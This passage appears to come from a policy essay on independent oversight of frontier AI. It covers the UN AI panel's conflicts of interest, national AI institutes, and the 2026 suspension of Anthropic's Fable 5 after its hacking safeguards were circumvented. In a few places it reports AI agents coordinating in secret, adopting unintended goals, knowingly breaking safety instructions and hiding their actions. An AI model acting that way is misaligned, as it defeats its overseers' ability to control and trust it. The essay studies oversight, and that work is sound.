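The order matters because a team of six with four months can assess only one risk area properly. A team led by Bengio or Hinton would be more likely to notice agents coordinating in secret, as OpenAI's did, while one led by Narayanan would be more likely to notice a hospital's booking agent sending patients to the wrong clinic. Both failures matter, and an honest team could miss either while looking for the other.

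A legislature can avoid leaving this to one person's judgement by listing the risks before it appoints anyone. It can also appoint two scientists who disagree and require them to publish their disagreements. The safety report already does some of this. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers to the second edition and Kapoor was one of its writers, but LeCun was not on either list. All four should have to say how the incidents of summer 2026 changed their views, since much of what the two sceptics are known for predates them.

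### Bengio and the five questions

Bengio's answers to the five questions depend on what an appointer wants him to do.

| Question | Reviewing published research | Testing or licensing frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Is he competent? | Yes, with specialists for subjects such as biology and economics | On methods, yes, but he has not trained a model at the frontier companies' scale |
| Who pays and appoints him? | Britain commissioned the safety report | A new overseer might pay him, but LawZero would still need its funders |
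| What can he see? | Published research and reviewers' comments | Only what a company or a law allows |
| Can he publish? | Yes, the writers control the text | It depends on the contract or the law |
| Can anyone act on his findings? | Governments can, but none has to | Yes, if the overseer has legal powers or reports to someone who does |

His lack of experience with the largest systems matters little in the first column but a lot in the second, where his lack of access matters even more. Bengio acknowledges in his letter that people inside frontier companies have vastly more information than the public. At the UN event he called for more research outside the companies, partly because studying AI's effects on people requires psychologists and social scientists. This is a good argument for funding universities, but a psychologist at a university can't see a company's incident reports either.

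Summarising the science is the only one of the four jobs that an eminent academic is well placed to lead, and Bengio needed more than 30 writers even for that. He could help design an evaluation, but engineers would have to build and run it, and someone without a competing project should sign the findings. Verifying a company's claims requires auditors with a right to see its records. Licensing requires a public mandate, and Bengio would have to leave LawZero and stop campaigning before he could credibly hold one. A professor working alone can read a company's published safety claims and explain where the evidence falls short.

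## Choosing the members of an international expert panel

A panel can dilute one scientist's interests and opinions, unless its members all share them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, has 40 members from 37 countries and a wide range of fields. It is harder to tell how independent they are of the AI companies.

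### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one report a year that summarises existing research on AI without recommending policies. The panel can also publish shorter briefs. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't specify who reviews the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or which interests disqualify a candidate. It also doesn't limit how many members may work for companies, so 20 companies with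 two members each could in theory fill the panel.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke traces such gaps to the negotiations. Almost everyone wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, but governments disagreed about their own role. Developing countries wanted governments to give some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They settled on a vague text and left the panel to write its own procedures. Oweke saw such talks from the developing countries' side, since he used to represent a bloc of 134 of them in UN negotiations on AI.

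The UN took applications for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates with two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men.

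The General Assembly voted on all 40 names at once in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and, as the Associated Press reports, complained that the selection was not transparent. Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank, but it could not vote against him alone. Anyone copying this procedure should publish the names a few weeks before the vote and invite objections to individual candidates, so that there is time to replace them.

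### Counting the members with company ties

Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. According to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at the business software company Salesforce. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google and Salesforce have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Meta competes with both.

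Four out of 40 is 10%, but the share is higher under broader definitions of a company tie. Each row of this table includes the members counted in the row above and adds more.

| What counts as a company tie | Members added | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job at a large US technology firm | Tadesse, Barral, Nickel, Savarese | 4 | 10% |
| Current post at any other company | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS) | 8 | 20% |
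| Co-founder of a technology company, present role unstated | Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions) | 10 | 25% |
| Past role at a technology company | Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud), Bengio (Element AI) | 12 | 30% |
| Co-founder of a company in another industry | Ressa (Rappler, a news site) | 13 | 32.5% |

Even 13 is probably too low, because the biographies are only two or three sentences long and seldom mention past jobs. Bengio's leaves out Element AI, and Haitao Song's names no employer. None mentions shares, and the only hint of company funding is Marivate's title, which includes the name of a South African bank, Absa. If the Abdallas' finding about computer science faculty holds for this panel, most of its professors have had company ties of some kind.

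The widest definition isn't necessarily the best one, since it treats the head of a small consultancy like a research director at Meta. A more useful test is whether a member's employer could gain or lose from what the panel writes. This is clearly true of the four members at American firms and of Neznamov, whose employer, Sberbank, develops language models. The panel's first report cites an article about one of those models.

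The limit of two members per nationality does little to restrict how many panel members work for American companies. The four employees of US firms come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Only two members are listed as American, but at least 11 work for American institutions. Eight of these hold posts at US universities, and the other three work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. An appointer who wants geographical balance should therefore consider where members' employers are based as well as members' nationalities.

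The share of company employees also matters within working groups. The panel's first report covers seven subject areas, so if the members split evenly, each area would have five or six people. One company employee would then be about a sixth of the group, and perhaps its only member who had worked on a frontier model. Publishing each group's membership would show readers which findings a company employee could have influenced.

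A panel benefits from hearing from company scientists, but they don't need to be members. They could comment on drafts, as they do for the International AI Safety Report.

### The first report and the question of consensus

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026, elected its co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said at a press briefing transcribed by the United Nations that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half.

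The panel's members did this work unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's report on a UN briefing. That saves the UN money, but in practice someone else pays for their time. A university may let a professor spend a day a week on public service, and a company may decide a seat on the panel is worth an employee's salary. Independent researchers without a regular income are the least able to take part. Paying members a modest fee would widen the choice of candidates and make it easier to refuse those whose employers are subsidising them.

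Some findings in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) are uncomfortable for AI companies. The panel sees no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could weaken democratic accountability. It describes the institutions needed for independent assessments as "embryonic". These passages give no sign that the four employees of American firms protected their employers, but outsiders cannot tell what the panel removed without seeing the earlier drafts.

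How much four members can influence a report depends on how the panel makes decisions. If it voted by simple majority, 21 votes would settle a disputed sentence, and four would matter only when the other members were closely divided. If every member had to accept the sentence, any one of them could insist on weakening it. Ressa told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", which suggests that each member had close to a veto. The report's disclaimer describes a looser arrangement, in which members broadly agree but need not endorse every point.

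Ressa presented this caution as a strength, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence. It may also have made the report more persuasive to governments that distrust one another. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, and that the report plays them down. A legislator would learn more from a passage that set out two views, the evidence for each and roughly how many members held each one. This would also reduce the power of a single member, who could record a dissent instead of holding out for weaker wording.

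On the day the members were appointed, the United Kingdom asked them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. Any new panel should do this before it starts drafting, because members who know which findings are in dispute can tell which rules would suit them.

### The brief on loss of control

On 21 September, nine weeks after OpenAI connected the break-in at Hugging Face to its own models, the panel released its next publication, a brief on what had gone wrong. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), names three conditions that could lead people to lose control of an AI system: the system has a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to do so. According to Bengio, all three had now occurred together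 in a real system.

The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, and it kept the evidence from this incident separate from what might happen with more capable agents.

Nine weeks is very fast for an international body. According to Oweke, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years to complete a full cycle of assessments. Oweke also notes that the AI panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The AI panel released this brief as an "advance unedited version". Its members had no right to inspect OpenAI's logs, so they depended on what the company and other investigators chose to disclose.

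The panel members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta also had a clear reason to recuse themselves from the brief, because it judged a company in which Microsoft has invested and with which the other two compete. Under the heart doctors' rule, they could have discussed the brief but not voted on its findings. When the panel announced the brief, it didn't say whether anyone had stepped aside.

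### Money, evidence and the secretariat

In its first report, the panel thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues object that the report omits how much each gave, on what conditions, and how much of the support was in cash. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests. They don't regard any of this as evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish the details and create a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

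The amounts matter because a donor who pays for one meeting has little influence, while one who pays for half the drafting staff could stop the work by withdrawing funding. Germany deserves particular attention because it is also funding LawZero. Tucker and colleagues suggest a pooled fund, so that nobody can match a government's money to a particular report.

The critics disclose their own ties, as they want the panel's members to do. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

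The critics' objection to the panel's evidence is harder to resolve. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet Tucker and colleagues say its claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives the example of the report's box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the post, the box relies on two Anthropic web pages and an article from Mozilla, the Firefox maker, which took part in Anthropic's programme for testing the model.

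A panel restricted to existing research can't avoid company evidence altogether, because companies sometimes publish the only results on a new model. But it could label every important number to show whether it came from the developer, a partner with access from the developer, or an unconnected group. A reader who saw three results in a row labeled as coming from Anthropic or its partners would then know how much outside checking the claim had received.

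Another question is whether the panel is independent of the UN itself, since the UN's digital technology office coordinates its secretariat. Oweke says that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job. They worried that UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donations, would try to influence the panel for their own benefit. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the panel on content. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as the ITU and UNESCO, but does not specify whether they too answered to the panel on content.

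In July the ITU announced its own project with the AI industry, the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, according to Common Dreams. Its members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission has no control over the scientific panel, but its first meeting was due in Geneva a week after the panel's report came out. Outsiders could easily confuse the two, especially as Salesforce has a senior employee on each.

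### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September, four days after the brief, an investigation in the British newspaper Byline Times, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel assessed. In response, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

At least one tie of this kind was already public, since Jaan Tallinn has backed both Anthropic and LawZero. It is hard to predict how such a tie would affect a report. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might welcome harsh findings about OpenAI, or fear that they would lead to costly rules for both companies. A disclosure form that covers only the member's own shares and jobs would not reveal the tie.

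After such an acknowledgement, the public needs to know which members have conflicts of interest and how they will handle them. By early December the panel had apparently published neither its members' declarations nor any new rules on disclosure or recusal. The UN should already have the information, because the resolution required every nominee to provide it.

### How other expert bodies handle conflicts

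Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with three established bodies. The table adds the UN AI panel and the EU's scientific panel on AI.

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The public can search each member's form in a database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |
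| UN AI panel | Members must disclose to the UN, with no published declarations so far |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Act requires public declarations |

The medicines agency's approach is the easiest to check. A journalist or former colleague can notice when a grant is missing from a form, and the study of social media research showed how often authors leave such ties out. Disclosure before a meeting, as at the World Health Organization, gives people time to object before the experts reach a conclusion. Under the IPCC's confidential review, members may reveal private matters, such as a partner's investments, but outsiders have to trust the committee.

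An AI panel could combine these methods by publishing members' employers, company grants and shareholdings in a database, and sending family matters to a committee that publishes only its decisions on recusal. Sitting members might reasonably object to publishing forms they had filled in for the UN alone, so a new panel should state in its call for candidates that these disclosures will be published. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers expert panels set up by a network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

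Governments are the bigger threat to independence at the IPCC. They help choose the questions its reports address, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, though the scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Any government can try to weaken a sentence it dislikes, but a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of a few activists. Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

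The UN AI panel's findings need no approval from the UN, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But governments can easily ignore findings they had no part in shaping. The United States, which by the panel's figures has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, voted against appointing the panel's members.

Before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise that combined a council of 40 states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts, and working groups. Such a council could decide which questions to study but have no right to edit the answers. States could still exclude awkward questions, so the experts would need the power to add their own.

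### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has given its own panel stricter rules on company ties and a route to legal action. The panel advises the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) limited the panel to 60 experts and recruits them through an open call. A national authority may vouch for a candidate's expertise, but the Commission selects the members. The Commission's call for candidates lists the members' tasks, which include advising on which models pose systemic risks and helping national authorities that ask for support.

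The European Commission's requirement that experts be independent of every AI provider would exclude the four employees of American firms from the UN panel, and probably Neznamov and Orús. It might also exclude Leslie Teo, who leads work on an open-source language model at AI Singapore, because the AI Act can treat an organisation as a provider even if it gives its model away. Bengio could also be excluded once LawZero releases a system. A strict rule against company ties can therefore exclude people who build AI for the public as well as those who build it for profit.

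The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the panel to adopt its rules of procedure by simple majority and review them at least every two years. The secretariat must also agree to the rules, which gives officials more say over the panel's methods than the UN's resolution does. But the EU's experts know from the start which procedures they have to write and how they will vote on them.

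Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company if it can show that its work requires that information. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. But after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an alert from the EU panel could lead the Commission to obtain the company's internal records, while the UN panel could only write about what was already public.

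### What to ask of a panel

An international panel is well suited to comparing conflicting studies, pointing out where evidence is missing, explaining an incident and giving the same evidence to every government, including those without their own AI experts. It has no laboratory of its own for testing frontier models. Some members could test them in their regular jobs, but they would then be working for a university or a company, under its contracts. The UN panel also can't license a model, order its withdrawal or compel a company to open its records.

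It can't even recommend that governments create a body to do those things. At the July briefing, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel hadn't said whether an international organisation should examine models before release. Bengio and Ressa replied that recommendations weren't their role. Their report had found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments may decide whether to change the panel's mandate during the UN's review of digital cooperation that year. If governments want the panel to do more than review research, they will have to give it staff, money and a right of access.

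## Giving the job to a government institute

A national institute can have the laboratory, full-time staff and company agreements that the UN panel lacks, but a minister can change its budget, leaders or purpose. The main public bodies for frontier AI are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers, but AISI has more testing experience.

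### The British, American and European bodies

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | UK science department | US Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Legal powers over AI companies | None | None of its own | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict a model or fine its maker |
| Early funding | £100 million in 2023 | $10 million in 2024 | Commission budget, with more than 140 staff planned in 2024 |
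| Unreleased models | Voluntary access | Voluntary access | Few rights before a model reaches the EU market |
| Recruitment from industry | Special allowances on top of civil service pay | Federal pay, far below company pay | Mostly EU citizens on Commission contracts |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes its own research, without details that would help attackers | Publishes through its parent agency | Must protect companies' trade secrets |

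AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce under Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. It can't compel a company to share a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that changing this would take new legislation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still consider AISI highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and has recruited strong technical staff although it pays less than the companies. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use its free testing software, Inspect. Sharing software makes their results easier to compare, but a fault in it could mislead all of them.

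AISI can also address the public and the head of government directly. Its directors wrote to the prime minister in November, and both AISI and his office published the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the day after it was dated.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that sets technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. The $10 million it received that year would have paid for about 16 researchers at the $635,000 cost used in the earlier example. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and also assigned it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A bill in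 Congress would give it a role in licensing private evaluators.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model against its maker's wishes, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and development on models that have not yet reached the market, so these powers are weakest before release, when AISI's agreements are most useful.

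### What an institute can find that a company hasn't published

AI companies mostly publish results for their own models, using tests and settings they choose. An institute can run the same tests on models from rival companies and rival countries.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

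No frontier company is well placed to produce this figure, because companies that sell closed models have a reason to make the gap look wide, and those that give their models away have a reason to make it look narrow. The figure is also useful to regulators, because a government that restricts a closed model for its hacking abilities may have only about half a year before an open model can do the same things. That could be long enough to repair important software, but such a short delay is a poor reason for a permanent ban. The comparison covers only hacking, so the gap may be quite different for biological weapons or the manipulation of users.

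### The order of June 2026

The US Commerce Department, rather than a government institute, took the most drastic action any government has taken against a released AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with restrictions on hacking tasks. Anyone who got round the restrictions might gain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release.

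Researchers at Amazon then found a way past them. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. 董's *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭”*, a Chinese account of the letter based on Bloomberg's reporting, notes that Lutnick cited the law on exports of civilian technology that foreign militaries could use for intelligence, but gave no specific reason for the restriction. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to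 check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) reports that the company had by then added safeguards and worked with federal agencies.

Officials gave the government's reasons to the press. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that someone had found a way past the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. In ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), he presented the controls as a way to make the company fix it, and wanted them lifted quickly. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business that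 Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. It also argued that no company can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry.

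A competent tester could have settled much of this dispute within days by giving the same code to GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, with and without the method, and then trying harder targets. If the two models found the same flaws, the method added little danger. If Fable 5 broke into well-defended systems, the officials were right to be alarmed, whatever the first demonstration had shown.

### What an impartial authority would have done

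| Step | An impartial authority | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the warning | Record who gave it and what they stand to gain | The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic |
| Check it | Have its own testers repeat the method and compare other models | Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, and so no test results |
| Hear the company | Send written evidence and set a short deadline | Officials made tense calls; Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
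| Choose a remedy | Use the narrowest measure that deals with the danger | A ban on foreign users shut the models down for everyone |
| Explain | Publish reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers | Officials gave their reasons to journalists |
| Review | Set an expiry date and allow an appeal | The order applied until further notice and lasted 18 days |

European law already requires some of these steps. The AI Act gives companies that make general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's product inspection rules. The authority must state the exact grounds for an order and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the danger is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

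In the government's defence, ten days would have been far too long if Fable 5 really had given hackers Mythos's abilities. Officials had also tried persuasion first, and they could hardly publish instructions for getting past the safeguards. Amazon's warning was credible partly because it put Amazon's own investment in Anthropic at risk, although Amazon also develops its own AI models. The government could still have given Anthropic written evidence in confidence and set a date for the order to lapse.

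The reversal doesn't show who was right. Anthropic might have added safeguards because the danger was real, or because its best products were offline and it would have agreed to almost anything reasonable. An independent test before and after the changes would have shown which explanation was correct.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the public sees this case, but it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick explained the review by saying it would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". That may be a proper aim for a commerce secretary, but an impartial authority shouldn't favor a particular result. It would be better for CAISI to test the model and publish its finding, a separate official to decide how to respond, and a court to hear any appeal.

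### Seventeen days without American models

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) any new models until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official's explanation began, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House also wanted to make American systems secure before partners saw the models.

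Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model there, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the request to the report of its reversal. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had already held back a model by the first of those dates.

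Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim, and a few weeks' delay might do little harm if the companies also delay the release. But in September a foreign government was able to interrupt the work of AISI, which Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded state-backed AI body, just by asking. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, did at least openly acknowledge the missing model. If the institute had kept quiet, the public would have assumed that it had tested Mythos 5.1 as usual.

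The British government announced new AI security measures the day after the Telegraph's report. Muncaster (2026) says in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they include changes to legislation. In mid-November, AISI still had no power to demand a model.

CAISI's closeness to politics also shows in how its findings are used. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American models in performance, cost and security. Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The tests may have been sound, but a minister who wants to promote American products will welcome such a finding. CAISI's reports are easier to trust if it is equally frank about American models. It has published tests of these too, including joint reports with AISI in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's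 o1.

### Ties between institutes and companies

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests. Suppose it finds that a company's model helped a tester plan a poisoning in 4 of 50 attempts. The institute could defend either publishing the number a week before the launch or telling the company privately. If it publishes, the company may not send it the next model. If it tells the company privately, the company may fix the fault and stay on good terms with the institute, but buyers and legislators never learn how close the company came to releasing the model unfixed.

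AISI also does research with companies whose models it tests, and has expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind. Joint research can teach an institute things it couldn't learn from questioning a model. The institute would be wise to keep staff who do this research from evaluating the partner's models, just as it would be wise to exclude a professor with a grant from that company.

People move between government and AI companies in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, who joined AISI to lead its research, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after she left. Sunak, whose government created the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. These moves are a reason to consider a waiting period for directors and ministers as well as testers, though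 they don't show that anyone was lenient.

Complaints about such ties began almost as soon as Britain set up its taskforce. In 2023 The Citizens, a British campaign group, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". The group objected to several people, some of whose ties matter much more than others.

The most serious case was Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI until 2021. He had also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that the taskforce chose as a technical partner. The Citizens couldn't establish whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, whose models the taskforce was about to examine. A published declaration of interests would have shown whether he did. He also needed to recuse himself from any decision to give the nonprofit work, because he had co-founded it. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US institute.

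The complaint about Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley Park summit, was weaker. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's investment company, Entrepreneur First. Their investment did not by itself give Clifford a financial stake in DeepMind, though he might still have felt grateful to them or hoped for more of their money.

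The Citizens also named Yoshua Bengio and his former student David Krueger. Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in grants announced between 2016 and 2022. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, but these grants gave him no stake in an AI company's profits. The better objection was that the taskforce drew several people from one school of thought, which could explain why the summit concentrated on extreme future risks. The Citizens made this objection too, but weakened it by treating every connection as equally suspicious.

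The government partly addressed this concern when it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce, saying he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models. The Citizens reasonably asked whether anything similar applied to the other members.

### Who controls an evaluation

Even an institute with no ties to a company may control very little of its own test. Adan and colleagues developed a four-part framework, called PAAI, for finding out how much it controls. They applied it to the twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by the international network of national institutes.

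- **Power** covers who designs the test and who controls the computing, data, money and model access it needs.
- **Access** covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, and for how long.
- **Adequacy** is about whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model.
- **Independence** is the ability to choose what to test, publish the results, and repeat the work later without anyone's approval.

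The two kinds of power can be in different hands, which produces four arrangements.

| Who designs the test | Who controls or runs the models | Adan and colleagues' name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
| The evaluator | Someone else | Dependent innovation | AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages |
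| Mostly someone else | Someone else | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's institute in the joint tests |
| Someone else | The evaluator runs them | Execution without design | EU AI Office in the joint tests |

Only two of the twelve African projects reached a high level of independence. One was Sunbird's study of speech recognition, which needed about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, and a foundation paid for the computing time. A small budget can be enough for an independent test if the evaluator has its own means of running it. None of the twelve documented access to unreleased versions of a company's models. In a project called Uhura, African researchers translated two English tests, on science and truthfulness, into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the authors.

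The joint tests took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore and Britain led all or part of each one, and ran models every time. The United States led and ran models in the first, contributed a little analysis to the second and was absent from the third. The EU AI Office led none of them and ran models once. It has the greatest legal power over frontier companies, but has done much less in these exercises than the British institute, which has no legal power over those companies.

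Kenya's institute took on more work with each test. In the second, it checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the third, on AI agents, it built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material, and helped analyse records of the cybersecurity tests. Its staff co-authored the resulting papers. But Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's has no documented role in running models.

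The software that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. The disagreement was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice such errors in Kiswahili, but there is no record that they could change the grader and rerun the test.

Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so Kenya may have done more than those documents mention, or may have agreed to specialise. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented role in running models either. Adan and colleagues' finding that independence follows control of resources is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

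The framework is also useful outside Africa. AISI designs its own tests and has the staff and software to run them, but in September it lost access to new American models because someone else controlled them. During those weeks, its position resembled dependent innovation. Two of the joint tests avoided this problem by using models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. An institute that wants results nobody can block should do some of its testing on such models, though it will learn less about the newest systems.

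### Signs that an institute is losing independence

An outsider can check most of the warning signs from public records.

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| Reports arrive late | The dates of the test, the model's release and the report |
| The mandate changes with the government | Old and new mission statements, and which research stopped |
| Criticism falls mainly on foreign companies | How the institute describes similar flaws in domestic models |
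| Access shrinks after a critical report | A list of the models each company submitted, and when |
| Ministers act before the testers report | Whether a technical finding came before the decision |
| Senior staff join companies they tested | Their last evaluation, and the date job talks began |

A single late report proves little, because a company may need several weeks to fix a flaw before anyone describes it in public. But if an institute usually publishes within a month and takes four months whenever a domestic company does badly, someone is probably holding the reports back. An institute can make such patterns visible by publishing the date it finishes each test, even while the findings remain confidential.

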